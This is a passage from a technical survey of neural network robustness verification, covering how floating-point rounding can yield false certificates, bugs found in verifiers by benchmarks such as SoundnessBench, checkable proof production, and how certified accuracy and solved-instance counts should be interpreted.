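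LipNeXt, the deterministic alternative to smoothing, produces certificates with no sampling error. However, Murray does not include it among the few methods that allow for rounding in the network, and its certificates still do not give the floating-point program that runs the absolute guarantees that Hu and colleagues call for.

### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing has one advantage here because its theorem applies to any base classifier, including the floating-point program itself, provided that certification and deployment use the same program. Rounding inside the network then doesn't invalidate the certificate, but rounding can still affect it in two other places.

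Rounding can make a calculated certified radius too large. Murray reports that Jin and colleagues found such radii, with adversarial examples between the true radius and the calculated one. A smoothing certificate's radius is also calculated numerically, as σ · Φ⁻¹(p), so both the vote share p and the radius need to be rounded down.

The noise is a more basic problem. The theorem assumes ideal Gaussian noise, but floating-point addition can preserve information about the original input that ideal noise would hide. In single precision, every noisy copy of the input 1 is a multiple of 2⁻²⁴, while noisy copies of the input 0 can fall between those multiples. A base classifier could in principle use this difference to tell the two inputs apart. An ordinary network is unlikely to do so, but the theorem is supposed to hold for every base classifier.

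This problem has a fairly simple solution for digital images. Pixels take whole-number brightness levels, so a program can round the noise to whole levels before adding it. Adding whole numbers of this size is exact, and it gives the same result as adding ideal noise and then rounding the noisy image. That rounding can count as part of the base classifier, as a denoiser can, so the theorem still applies to attacks that also use whole levels. The program must still draw the rounded noise with the correct probabilities.

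### What it costs to account for rounding

Some verifiers have accounted for rounding from early on. DeepZ and DeepPoly, by Singh and colleagues, keep upper and lower limits on rounding errors as they propagate bounds. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, uses intervals with outward rounding to keep its own calculations sound. Jia and Rinard note that the results of such methods still depend on how the network is run. Switching to a faster convolution algorithm or a less precise chip can invalidate them, so they suggest that every verifier state which implementations its proofs cover.

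Allowing for rounding can also make bounds much looser. Murray compared the new Lipschitz method with GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. The table gives certified accuracy without and then with an allowance for single-precision rounding in the network.

| Dataset | Murray, without | Murray, with | GPUPoly, without | GPUPoly, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4% | 95.2% | 97.1% | 90.5% |
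| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.5% | 78.5% | 49.4% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 41.3% | 0.02% |

GPUPoly certified a smaller region around each image, so the difference in region size does not favour Murray's method. GPUPoly adds a rounding allowance to every product in the calculation, and these allowances build up through the layers, while Murray's method adds a single allowance to the final margin. On CIFAR-10, Murray recovered some of the lost certified accuracy, raising it from 17.0 to 27.5 percent, by also running each image in double precision and measuring the actual difference.

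Murray's implementation handles only networks with fully connected layers and ReLUs. The image classifiers had at most twelve hidden layers, each with up to 512 neurons. The theory assumes that the computer rounds each operation separately according to the standard rules, which excludes some specialized hardware. Neither method certified anything at half precision, a format with 11 significant bits.

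Other approaches have tighter size limits. Murray notes that FMIPVerify, a mixed-integer verifier that accounts for floating-point execution, was evaluated on MNIST images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels. An exact solver would need exact arithmetic at every step that turns a network into a mixed-integer program, and Jia and Rinard doubt that this would be fast enough. Its proofs would also apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard say they know of no deep learning library that provides it.

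Verifiers for ordinary software can analyze the actual floating-point code. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 small verification problems in C with known answers. The problems range from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per problem.

On average, the tools gave the correct answer on 11 percent of the problems, gave a wrong answer on 3 percent, and reached no conclusion on the rest. They did best on individual network layers, with 42 percent correct, but solved only 3 percent of the reinforcement learning problems and none of the probability density problems. Manino and colleagues took the last two groups from VNN-COMP because their networks were comparatively small.

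CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. All five authors help develop ESBMC, although they ran the standard version unmodified. Four of the eight tools gave wrong answers, so a tool that reasons about the real code is not necessarily reliable.

It may be easier to change the network. In a quantized network, weights and neuron values are whole-number multiples of fixed steps, so sums are exact in any order as long as the numbers stay within range. Jia and Rinard describe a related method for floating-point hardware. If the permitted outputs are far enough apart compared with the rounding error, rounding each result to the nearest one removes the error completely. Verifiers for networks with only two possible weight values can already be both sound and complete. However, Cordeiro and colleagues point out that whole-number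 networks need different verification methods from those in α,β-CROWN and similar tools.

### Does this matter without a malicious supplier?

Someone could object that the most dramatic failures involve networks built to deceive, whereas engineers have no reason to sabotage the networks they train, and ordinary rounding errors are tiny.

Murray's experiments support part of this objection. The false certificates for the three ordinary single-precision classifiers had radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, while researchers usually certify these classifiers at radii between 0.141 and 0.3. At the usual radii, Murray searched around every certified test image for another valid image that the running network classified differently, and found none. The search could have missed such images, but most certificates had margins far larger than the possible rounding error.

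Murray then changed the weights to make rounding errors larger. The new networks lost less than two percentage points of ordinary accuracy, and the certifier's results hardly changed. The same search now disproved 24 certificates on MNIST, 204 on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9 percent of the CIFAR-10 certificates. A certifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot distinguish these networks from the originals.

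The objection applies less well to Jia and Rinard's results. They did not alter the networks, and they used standard radii of 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. An attacker needed to control only the inputs. But they deliberately moved each image to the edge of what the verifier could prove, and a user would rarely meet such an image by chance. They showed that an attacker can produce failures, but did not estimate how often failures happen in normal use.

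Lower precision makes accidental failures more likely. When Murray ran the same search at half precision, the radii of the false certificates rose to between about 0.0004 and 0.009. These are still below the usual radii, but thousands of times larger than those found in single precision. Chip makers now offer 8-bit formats, so evidence from single-precision networks may not apply to the hardware that runs a network.

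The objection is reasonable for a designer who trains a network, runs it in single precision and certifies it by a wide margin. It is much weaker for a regulator or customer who receives a network from somebody else. Zombori and colleagues expect public authorities to use verification when they approve AI systems, and a dishonest supplier could then exploit weaknesses in the verifier. Buyers most need an independent proof when they cannot trust the supplier, and a verifier that is reliable only if the supplier is honest cannot give them one.

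### Neither community took enough care

This problem affects verifiers from both communities, even though soundness is the main requirement in formal methods. Katz and colleagues discussed rounding when they presented Reluplex but chose floating-point arithmetic because it was faster. Zombori and colleagues write that the developers of nnenum, a verifier presented at CAV in 2020, deliberately made the same choice. In machine learning, Jia and Rinard obtained their false proofs from CROWN and from MIPVerify, which appeared at ICLR.

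Verifiers still commonly assume real arithmetic. Murray lists seven current ones that assume it both in the network and in their own calculations, including α,β-CROWN from machine learning and Marabou, nnenum and NNV from formal methods. α,β-CROWN won the 2026 verification competition, whose organizers check counterexamples by running the network in a fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this run also uses floating-point arithmetic and may differ from the real-valued network that many verifiers assume.

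Formal methods researchers had less excuse, because their field already had techniques for analysing floating-point programs. Antoine Miné published one in 2004, and Singh and colleagues used it in DeepZ and DeepPoly. The warnings came from both communities. Zombori and colleagues published theirs at ICLR and Szász and colleagues at ICML, both machine learning conferences, while Jia and Rinard presented theirs at the Static Analysis Symposium, a conference on program analysis.

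## Checking the verifier itself

A verifier with a sound method can still give wrong answers, because its code may contain bugs. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, reports that two leading verifiers for deep neural networks (DNNs), α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each have about 20,000 lines of code.

A user can easily check a "violated" answer by running the network on the counterexample that comes with it. A "proved" answer usually comes with nothing to check, and no single run can confirm it, because it concerns every input in the ball. Ladner and colleagues write that when tools disagree in the 2026 verification competition, the organizers accept a "violated" answer only if it comes with a valid counterexample. The rules do not require a tool to supply anything with a "proved" answer.

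Complexity theory suggests that this difference will never quite disappear. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) point out that a counterexample is always short, but that if every true property also had a short proof, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal. Whether they are equal is a major open problem, so some true properties may have no short proof.

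The trusted base of a result is the code one has to trust in order to trust the result. A "violated" answer requires trusting only the software that runs the network, which the user has to trust anyway, while a "proved" answer requires trusting the whole verifier, including every library and solver it calls. Researchers have tried to find errors in verifiers with test problems, to shrink the trusted base by having verifiers output their proofs, and to prove the remaining code correct.

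### Test problems with known answers

Most test problems for verifiers have no known answer, so a false "proved" can go unnoticed. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, returned "proved" on every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier. No other tool found a counterexample to any of them, but Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound.

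*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts this episode and introduces a benchmark built around planted counterexamples. Each counterexample is a random point near the edge of a perturbation ball that the network was trained to misclassify. Hiding these points was the hard part, because verifiers usually start with an adversarial attack, and if the attack finds the planted point, the verifier returns "violated" without running the code that the benchmark is meant to test. The training therefore also had to make the network resist attacks in the rest of the ball.

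These two aims conflict. Zhou and colleagues got no hidden counterexamples when they trained only against the latest attack on each image, as adversarial training normally does. The method worked once they kept the attacks from the last 300 rounds and stopped rewarding the network for favoring the wrong class by more than a small margin. They then discarded every planted point that a much stronger attack could find with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks. They added 260 ordinary problems so that developers could not assume every property was false.

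The table shows how many planted counterexamples each verifier missed when it answered "proved". Each heading gives the number planted in networks of that type.

| Verifier | Average pooling (20) | Tanh (18) | Vision transformer (20) | All others (148) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 0 | 10 | 19 | 0 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 0 | not supported | 0 |
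| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | not supported | 0 |

(The figures for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are for splitting on neurons. When they split on inputs instead, they gave seven and four false proofs.)

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which mishandled average pooling. A pooling layer averages the values in a small window, then moves the window along by a fixed step. The library assumed that the step always equals the width of the window. If it doesn't, the library computed bounds for the wrong layer and gave no warning. Its developers have since fixed the error. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how their program works with part of the commercial solver Gurobi, but nobody has found the exact cause.

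Two leading verifiers gave the same ten false answers because they shared a library, so agreement between verifiers is weaker evidence than it seems. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) report in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* that the competition has settled some disagreements over numerical tolerance by majority vote. Voting does not protect against an error that several tools share.

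SoundnessBench comes from machine learning researchers, and it exposed an error in a verifier that some of them had helped to build. Huan Zhang, the first author of CROWN and faculty advisor to the α,β-CROWN team, is one of its authors. This is evidence against the idea that machine learning researchers are careless about soundness.

Passing the benchmark is only modest evidence that a verifier is sound. Zhou and colleagues added bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see which ones the benchmark would catch. On four of the networks, they had to shrink the bounds by 26 to 50 percent before either verifier gave a false proof. In another test, they made the verifiers drop some of the new cases at every step of branch and bound, and a false proof appeared only when at least 38 percent were dropped. A verifier with a smaller bug would mostly have run out of time on these problems, and so would have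 passed.

A verifier can also test itself as it runs. ACT, a 2026 competition entrant from the University of New South Wales, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values lie within the bounds it has computed. A single value outside these bounds reveals a bug, even if no counterexample to the property exists.

Logical formulas are another source of test cases with known answers. The construction behind the NP-completeness proof turns a formula into a network that is robust exactly when the formula has no solution. For example, the formula "x and not x" has no solution. In its network, the two clauses score x and 1 − x, which always add up to 1, and the remaining term cannot raise the total. A counterexample would need a total of 2, so the network is robust. The competition benchmark SAT ReLU also encodes formulas as networks. Some of the formulas are satisfiable and some are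 not, so the benchmark can reveal both false proofs and false counterexamples. An ordinary solver for logical formulas can supply the right answers, so they do not depend on any neural network verifier. But these networks look little like trained ones, and a verifier could pass the test despite a serious bug in its code for average pooling.

Troxell and colleagues, a group of statisticians and mathematicians, build networks that are robust by design. One of their constructions starts with the function

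t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b)

which equals t for every x between a and b. If the perturbation ball lies in that interval, any network placed after this function receives the same value t throughout the ball, so its output cannot change. The second network can be as large and complicated as the tester likes.

Troxell and colleagues made 225 problems with nine such constructions and ran five verifiers on them. Every network was supposed to be robust, but Marabou returned "violated" on five problems, NeuralSAT on two and nnenum on one. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT gave no wrong answers. Troxell and colleagues attribute most of the errors to numerical tolerances. Suppose class A scores 1.00005 in the running example, so the smallest margin in the ball is 0.00005. A verifier that lets x exceed its limit of 1 by 0.0001 can report x = 1.0001 as a counterexample, because the margin there is −0.00005.

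Before 2026, the competition also allowed a tolerance of this kind, so "proved" and "violated" could both count as correct for the same problem. Ladner and colleagues now require the input to stay exactly within its limits. They still accept a counterexample if the network's outputs miss the required condition by no more than 0.0001, but no longer use such a counterexample to mark another tool's "proved" as wrong.

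Some of the answers Troxell and colleagues give are less certain than the researchers suggest. For 31 problems, they used mixed-integer programming to compute the largest radius at which the network is robust, and solvers for such programs usually round. Several of the disputed "violated" answers were for problems in this group whose radius was 99.9 percent of the computed limit. Another 22 problems use polynomial functions in place of ReLUs. For these, they relied on a search from 50 random starting points, which found no place in the ball where the class changes, but such a search is not a proof. The answers to the other 172 problems rest on mathematical arguments about how the networks are built.

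Tests on a separate set of networks that were not robust revealed a more serious bug. To prove robustness, a verifier has to rule out a counterexample for every wrong class. One widely used verifier, which the paper does not name, checked the classes in turn during a preliminary step but reported only the last result. If an attack could turn class A into B but not into C, and the verifier checked C last, the verifier answered "proved". The developers have fixed the bug.

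### Proofs that a small program can check

A user can have the verifier output a proof and check that proof with a much simpler program, instead of testing the whole verifier. This is standard practice for tools that solve logical formulas. Isac and colleagues, who come from formal methods, brought it to neural network verification by extending the verifier Marabou.

The proof is a tree that records the verifier's search. Each branching point names the ReLU on which the verifier split, and each leaf normally lists numbers that show its case is impossible. These numbers are multipliers. By Farkas' lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, you can multiply each one by a non-negative number and add the results to get an obvious contradiction, such as 1.5 ≤ 1. Finding the multipliers takes work, but checking them requires only multiplication and addition.

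In the running example, let p be the output of the first ReLU and q the output of the second. A counterexample would need p + q ≥ 1.5. A proof that there is none could go like this:

1. Split on the first ReLU, whose input is x.
2. If it is active, x lies between 0 and 1. Then p ≤ 1, and q ≤ 0 because the second ReLU's input, −x, is not positive. Multiplying each inequality by 1 and adding gives 1.5 ≤ 1.
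3. If it is inactive, x lies between −1 and 0. Then p ≤ 0 and q ≤ 1, which gives the same contradiction.

Farkas' lemma cannot justify the limits on p and q directly, because a ReLU is not linear. The proof therefore includes them as lemmas, each labeled with the rule that justifies it. Here the rule is that if a ReLU's input is at most u, its output is at most the larger of u and 0. The developers of the verifier and the checker have to agree on the list of rules beforehand.

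The checker first confirms that the root of the tree matches the original question. It then checks that every split covers both states of a ReLU, that every lemma follows a permitted rule, and that every leaf leads to a contradiction. It does not have to search. If a bug made the verifier skip a case, the tree would lack a branch and the checker would reject it.

Isac and colleagues tried this on four properties of each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou proved 113 of the 180 properties, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves. The checker accepted 97 of the proofs in full and rejected 77 leaves across the other 16. Isac and colleagues then gave the 77 rejected cases to cvc5, a slower general-purpose solver that does not rely on rounded arithmetic. It confirmed each in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers were correct despite the flawed proofs.

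Writing the proofs added only 5.7 percent to the running time on average, and checking them usually took much less time than finding them. The true overhead is probably higher, because Isac and colleagues had to switch off parts of Marabou that make it faster but could not yet produce proofs for their steps. Marabou also simplifies each problem before it starts recording, so its proofs do not cover that stage.

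Proof size is also a problem, because the number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a way to remove lemmas that the final contradiction does not need. The best version cut proof size by 37 to 82 percent and checking time by 30 to 88 percent, but added 7 to 20 percent to the verifier's running time.

Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose proving the property for a smaller network instead. Suppose that two neurons both have outputs between 0.4 and 0.5 and feed into the next layer with weights 1 and 2. Together they contribute between 1.2 and 1.5. The smaller network leaves out both neurons and adds that interval to the next layer, so its possible outputs include all those of the original. A complete proof then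 has two parts:

- a proof that the smaller network has the property
- a proof that the smaller network's outputs include those of the original, so that the property carries over

If the smaller network allows a counterexample that fails on the original, the program puts some detail back and tries again. Elboher and colleagues presented this method at the 2025 Symposium on AI Verification as work in progress, without a full implementation or evaluation, so nobody yet knows how much space it saves.

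These methods all depend on Marabou. Zhou and colleagues object more generally that proof production does not help with the many verifiers that cannot write proofs. Duong and colleagues, who also develop NeuralSAT, responded with a format that several verifiers can share. Their proof lists only the states of the ReLUs at each leaf. For the running example, it would contain little more than "first ReLU active" and "first ReLU inactive". It has no multipliers or lemmas, so it is compact and easy for a verifier to write, but the checker has more work to do.

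For each leaf, the checker translates the network into a mixed-integer program, fixes the listed ReLUs and uses Gurobi to check whether a counterexample is still possible. A leaf may leave many other ReLUs undecided, so Gurobi may have to search through further cases. The checker is therefore partly a second verifier, although it uses a different and simpler method than the verifier it checks.

Duong and colleagues added the format to α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, and tested it on 400 problems with 16 networks of up to 3,920 neurons. The checker confirmed between 93.7 and 99.4 percent of the proofs, depending on the verifier. NeuralSAT's proofs had a median of 36 leaves and α,β-CROWN's had 180, but NeuralSAT's leaves were harder to check. On 54 problems that Marabou had proved, Marabou's own checker took a median of 4 seconds and at worst 785. The new checker took a median of 3 seconds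 and at worst 38. (The slides for the talk label these medians as means, which must be a slip, since the figures would otherwise be impossible.)

The new checker has only about 800 lines of code, but its trusted base also includes Gurobi, a large commercial program whose code users cannot inspect. Zombori and colleagues fooled MIPVerify by exploiting rounding in this kind of solver. A submitted version of the paper calls the checking algorithm "proven correct", but the argument for its correctness assumes the solver is correct. Automated testing explored possible paths through the checker's code only to a limited depth. Isac and colleagues' checker is slower on hard problems, but it confirms each contradiction with simple arithmetic and calls an outside solver only when a leaf fails.

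Duong and colleagues presented this work at NeurIPS in 2025. It shows that the leading machine learning conference would publish work on checkable proofs, and that a verifier with roots in machine learning can produce them. The paper is not evidence that machine learning researchers had started to demand such proofs, because the team's background is in software verification.

### Proving the checker correct

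A proof checker can have bugs too. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a verifier is usually too complicated to verify, and doesn't need to be verified if it produces proofs, but the checker should still be verified. Marabou's original checker is an ordinary C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, rewrote Marabou's proof checker in Imandra, which is a programming language and a theorem prover. They could therefore write the checker and prove, in the same system, that it accepts a proof only if the original problem has no solution. The trusted base shrinks to Imandra itself and the software that translates the network and the property into a problem for the checker. Bugs in Marabou can no longer lead to a false proof that the checker accepts.

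This certainty takes computing time. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes an earlier version of the checker with several settings. Users can choose slower data structures that Imandra has verified, or let the checker accept some parts of a proof unchecked, which puts the code that produced those parts back into the trusted base.

If a certifier is simple enough, the certifier itself can be verified, which removes the need for separate proofs. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler et al., CAV 2025) does this for a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check that a program meets its specification. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant, as LipNeXt does, so it needs only a few matrix calculations for each network and a short test for each input. A branch-and-bound verifier has far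 more code to prove correct.

The specification requires local robustness at every radius that the program certifies. Earlier certifiers of this type often failed to guarantee this even in theory. Many estimated the constant by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. If the true constant is 5 and the margin is 2, the class cannot change within a distance of 0.4. A program that stops early with an estimate of 4 would claim 0.5. Tobler and colleagues instead compute a value that they prove is an upper bound on the constant.

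They applied the certifier to the three image classifiers that Murray later tested. These are larger than the ACAS Xu networks but tiny compared with the largest version of LipNeXt. The method also gives useful radii only if training has kept the Lipschitz constant small, so it would be of little use for assessing an ordinary network.

Murray's false certificates came from this verified program, but they do not contradict the Dafny proof, because its specification leaves out rounding in the network. Anyone who relies on a formally verified certifier therefore still has to check whether its specification describes the system they plan to use.

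## Certified accuracy and solved instances as measures

Even if every "proved" from a verifier is true, researchers still have to summarize thousands of separate answers in figures that others can compare, and the two communities do this differently. Machine learning papers usually compare networks on a fixed dataset and radius, and report certified accuracy. Formal methods papers usually compare verifiers on a fixed set of networks and properties, and report how many problems each verifier solved and how long it took.

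### What each measure counts

Take a test set of n inputs. For a network f, a radius ε and a verifier with time limit T,

certified accuracy = (1/n) × the number of inputs that f classifies correctly and at which the verifier proves f robust, for radius ε, within time T

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, treat this as the primary metric of certified training.

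In formal methods, the unit is the instance, which consists of one network, one property and one time limit. For a given set of instances,

instances solved = the number for which the verifier correctly answers "proved" or "violated" within the time limit

A counterexample near a test image therefore counts against the network's certified accuracy but adds to the verifier's solved instances, because a counterexample settles whether the property holds. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 instances of safeNLP, a benchmark of two small sentence classifiers. Of those answers, 662 were counterexamples, so the classifiers had the required property in only 39 percent of instances.

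Solved instances include both proofs and counterexamples, so the verifier that solves more instances may prove fewer properties. On the competition's main set of 3,373 instances, PyRAT solved 2,679 and NeuralSAT solved 2,637, but NeuralSAT proved more properties (1,639 compared with 1,586). PyRAT solved more instances overall because it found more counterexamples.

Competition reports label proofs UNSAT and counterexamples SAT, which can confuse newcomers. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) explains that the problem file describes a counterexample, so "satisfiable" means that a counterexample exists and the property is false.

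### Cactus plots

The number of solved instances doesn't show how fast a verifier is, so many formal methods papers include a cactus plot. Each verifier has a curve drawn through its times on the instances it solved, sorted from fastest to slowest. The horizontal axis gives the number of instances solved and the vertical axis gives the time. A curve that extends further to the right means the verifier solved more instances, and a lower curve means it solved them faster. Brix and colleagues include a cactus plot for the whole 2022 competition.

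Suppose verifier A solves five instances, in 1, 1, 2, 3 and 50 seconds, and verifier B solves six, in 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 seconds. A's curve starts lower, but B's extends further. A would win four to none with a 5-second limit, but B would win six to five with a one-minute limit. The plot shows both results, whereas a solved count gives only the result for the chosen limit.

A cactus plot does not show which instances a verifier solved. Two verifiers might have solved completely different ones, in which case a user would do best to run both. The plot also does not usually separate proofs from counterexamples. Many verifiers start with an adversarial attack, so the fast part of a curve may reflect the attack more than the method of proof.

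### Three factors in certified accuracy

Certified accuracy looks like a property of a network, but it is a product of three factors:

certified accuracy = a × r × v

- a is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly.
- r is the share of those inputs at which the network really is robust.
- v is the share of those robust inputs for which the verifier finds a proof in time.

The product a × r is the true robust accuracy. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a distribution of inputs, as the probability that the network is both correct and robust at a random one. A network that returns "cat" for every image is robust everywhere, and any reasonable verifier can prove it. On a test set with ten equally common classes, its certified accuracy is 10 percent, because its accuracy a is 10 percent, while r and the share of robust cases that the verifier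 proves are both 100 percent.

The verifier's share, v, can vary greatly. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig et al., 2026) applied three verifiers to one MNIST network with 500 hidden units, at a radius of 0.1. The simplest used a linear relaxation, which treats each ReLU separately. The most computationally demanding used a semidefinite relaxation, which also tracks products of pairs of values in the network. The third, the paper's own method, tracks only a small selection of those products.

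| Method | Certified accuracy | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear relaxation | 12.31% | – |
| Selected products | 52.31% | 0.31 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 86.15% | 328.98 |

The network withstood a PGD attack on 90.00 percent of the images, so its true robust accuracy is between 86.15 and 90.00 percent. The linear verifier therefore proved only about one in seven of the robust images. Someone who saw only the verifier's result would think the network was fragile.

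Even rewriting a network can change v. The competition benchmark ReluSplitter rewrites existing networks so that they compute exactly the same function but have more undecided ReLUs. Accuracy and true robustness stay the same, since both depend only on the function, but proofs become harder to find. On 120 instances that mixed original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved all 120, while SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that runs an attack and then tries linear bounds without splitting, solved 52.

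### Bounds on true robust accuracy

Researchers can rarely compute true robust accuracy, but they can bound it from both sides:

accuracy under attack ≥ true robust accuracy ≥ certified accuracy

Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and on which a particular attack fails. It can overstate the network's true robust accuracy because attacks can miss counterexamples. Certified accuracy can understate it because a verifier can fail to prove that a robust input is robust. Maleki and Adibi call such inputs the verifier's false negatives.

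The chain assumes a sound verifier and the same test inputs throughout. If a paper reports a certified accuracy above the accuracy under attack on the same inputs, the verifier, the attack code or the bookkeeping has an error. Comparing individual images is a better check, since a single image with both a proof and a valid counterexample reveals an error even when the totals look plausible.

The lower bound on robust accuracy from verification sometimes equals the upper bound from attacks. For one of the CIFAR-10 networks that Maleki and colleagues tested at a radius of 2/255, two verifiers certified 39.5 percent of 200 images, and the network withstood PGD on 39.5 percent. Its true robust accuracy on those images is therefore exactly 39.5 percent.

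The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be wide. One paper took an MNIST network trained for a perturbation radius of 0.1 and checked it at 0.15. The network withstood the attack on 32 percent of 300 images, but the paper's own verifier certified only 8 percent, and α,β-CROWN ran out of memory. The true robust accuracy on those images could be anywhere from 8 to 32 percent.

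### What timeouts leave undecided

If a complete verifier checks every test image, its timeouts give another upper bound. Each image that it neither certifies nor abandons must be misclassified or have a counterexample nearby, so

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ certified accuracy + share of timeouts

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University collected the necessary figures for Challenging Certified Training, a benchmark in the 2026 competition. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on each, using 10,000 test images and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is a standard seven-layer convolutional network, and the wide version has more units in each layer. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The last column of the table adds the range implied by the figures in Ladner and colleagues.

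| Dataset and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
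| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

The ordinary CNN-7 has a certified accuracy almost 6 points higher than the wide one on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. But the wide network's range contains the ordinary one's, so it is unclear from these figures which is more robust. The ranges for the other two pairs also overlap, although only slightly at 8/255.

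The wide network has fewer proofs than the ordinary one, but it also has fewer known failures. A misclassified image is its own counterexample, so a verifier should not time out on one. If all the timeouts were on correctly classified images, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 10.92 percent of the test images with the ordinary network and 10.76 percent with the wide one. Adding the misclassified images brings the known failures to 27.38 percent and 25.39 percent, respectively.

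Each network's true robust accuracy depends on the share of its timed-out images that are really robust, and nobody knows that share. If it is the same for both networks, the wide network has the higher true robust accuracy whenever the share is above about 74 percent. A verifier may time out on an image because a proof needs too many splits or because the counterexample is hard to find. Wider networks have more ReLUs to split, so much of the difference in certified accuracy could well come from the verifier.

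Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 (4.99 percent) timed out, and these timeouts are concentrated in the cases that matter most for comparing the two networks. At 2/255, the number of images that timed out for the wide network is more than twice the difference in certified images between the two networks.

A longer time limit would narrow the ranges, but researchers who compare training methods may not need one. Kaulen and colleagues looked for the best available combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Reducing the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds did not change which combinations were best, and it cut the total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours. On TinyImageNet, they needed a limit of 250 seconds to keep the best combinations unchanged.

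Kaulen and colleagues showed that a shorter time limit hardly changes the ranking by certified accuracy, but not that this ranking matches the ranking by true robust accuracy. One type of network may be harder for a verifier than another at both 100 and 1,000 seconds, so the uncertainty about the two CIFAR-10 networks remains.

### Why solved counts do not convert into accuracy

The people who build competition benchmarks usually choose instances for difficulty, so dividing the number of proofs by the number of instances usually does not give certified accuracy. It would if the instances were a random sample of test images.

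Brix and colleagues advise benchmark designers to avoid problems that no verifier can solve and problems that every verifier can solve. An instance that every verifier solves does not show which verifier is better. On a 2026 benchmark of malware classifiers, for example, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances, which leaves almost no room for a sophisticated verifier to do better.

The competition's ViT benchmark shows how much this selection can remove. It uses two vision transformers that classify CIFAR-10 images, with a perturbation radius of 1/255. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed the benchmark, discarded every image on which a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts succeeded, and every image that a basic method similar to CROWN could easily verify. The team then picked 100 of the remaining images at random for each network.

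A made-up example shows what this does to the figures. Suppose two networks are tested on 1,000 images each:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 400 | 400 |
| Broken by the attack | 200 | 200 |
| Easy to verify | 250 | 50 |
| Remaining | 150 | 350 |

The benchmark takes 100 of the remaining images for each network, and a verifier proves robustness on 60 of them in both cases. If the samples are typical, network 1 has a certified accuracy of 34 percent, which is 25 percent from the easy images plus 60 percent of the remaining 15 percent. Network 2 has 26 percent, which is 5 percent plus 60 percent of 35 percent. The solved counts are the same because the benchmark leaves out the easy images, which account for the difference in certified accuracy.

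The CIFAR-100 benchmark, which uses photographs in 100 classes, has a similar filter but keeps some instances with known counterexamples, about 18 percent of the total, to help expose unsound verifiers. SuperSimple found 33 counterexamples there and proved none of the 200 properties. Its proofs rely on CROWN and a tuned version of it, and the benchmark's designers had already removed everything that plain CROWN could prove, so this result does not show that SuperSimple's certified accuracy on these networks is zero.

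Filtering out instances that attacks have broken also makes false proofs harder to notice. On the ViT benchmark, ACT proved all 200 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 123, but the benchmark's designers warn that it may not reveal unsoundness.

Challenging Certified Training uses a different kind of selection. Kaulen sorted the 10,000 tasks for each network by how long α,β-CROWN had needed, then sampled from each group:

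| Time needed | Instances per network | Instances in total |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 seconds | 2 | 12 |
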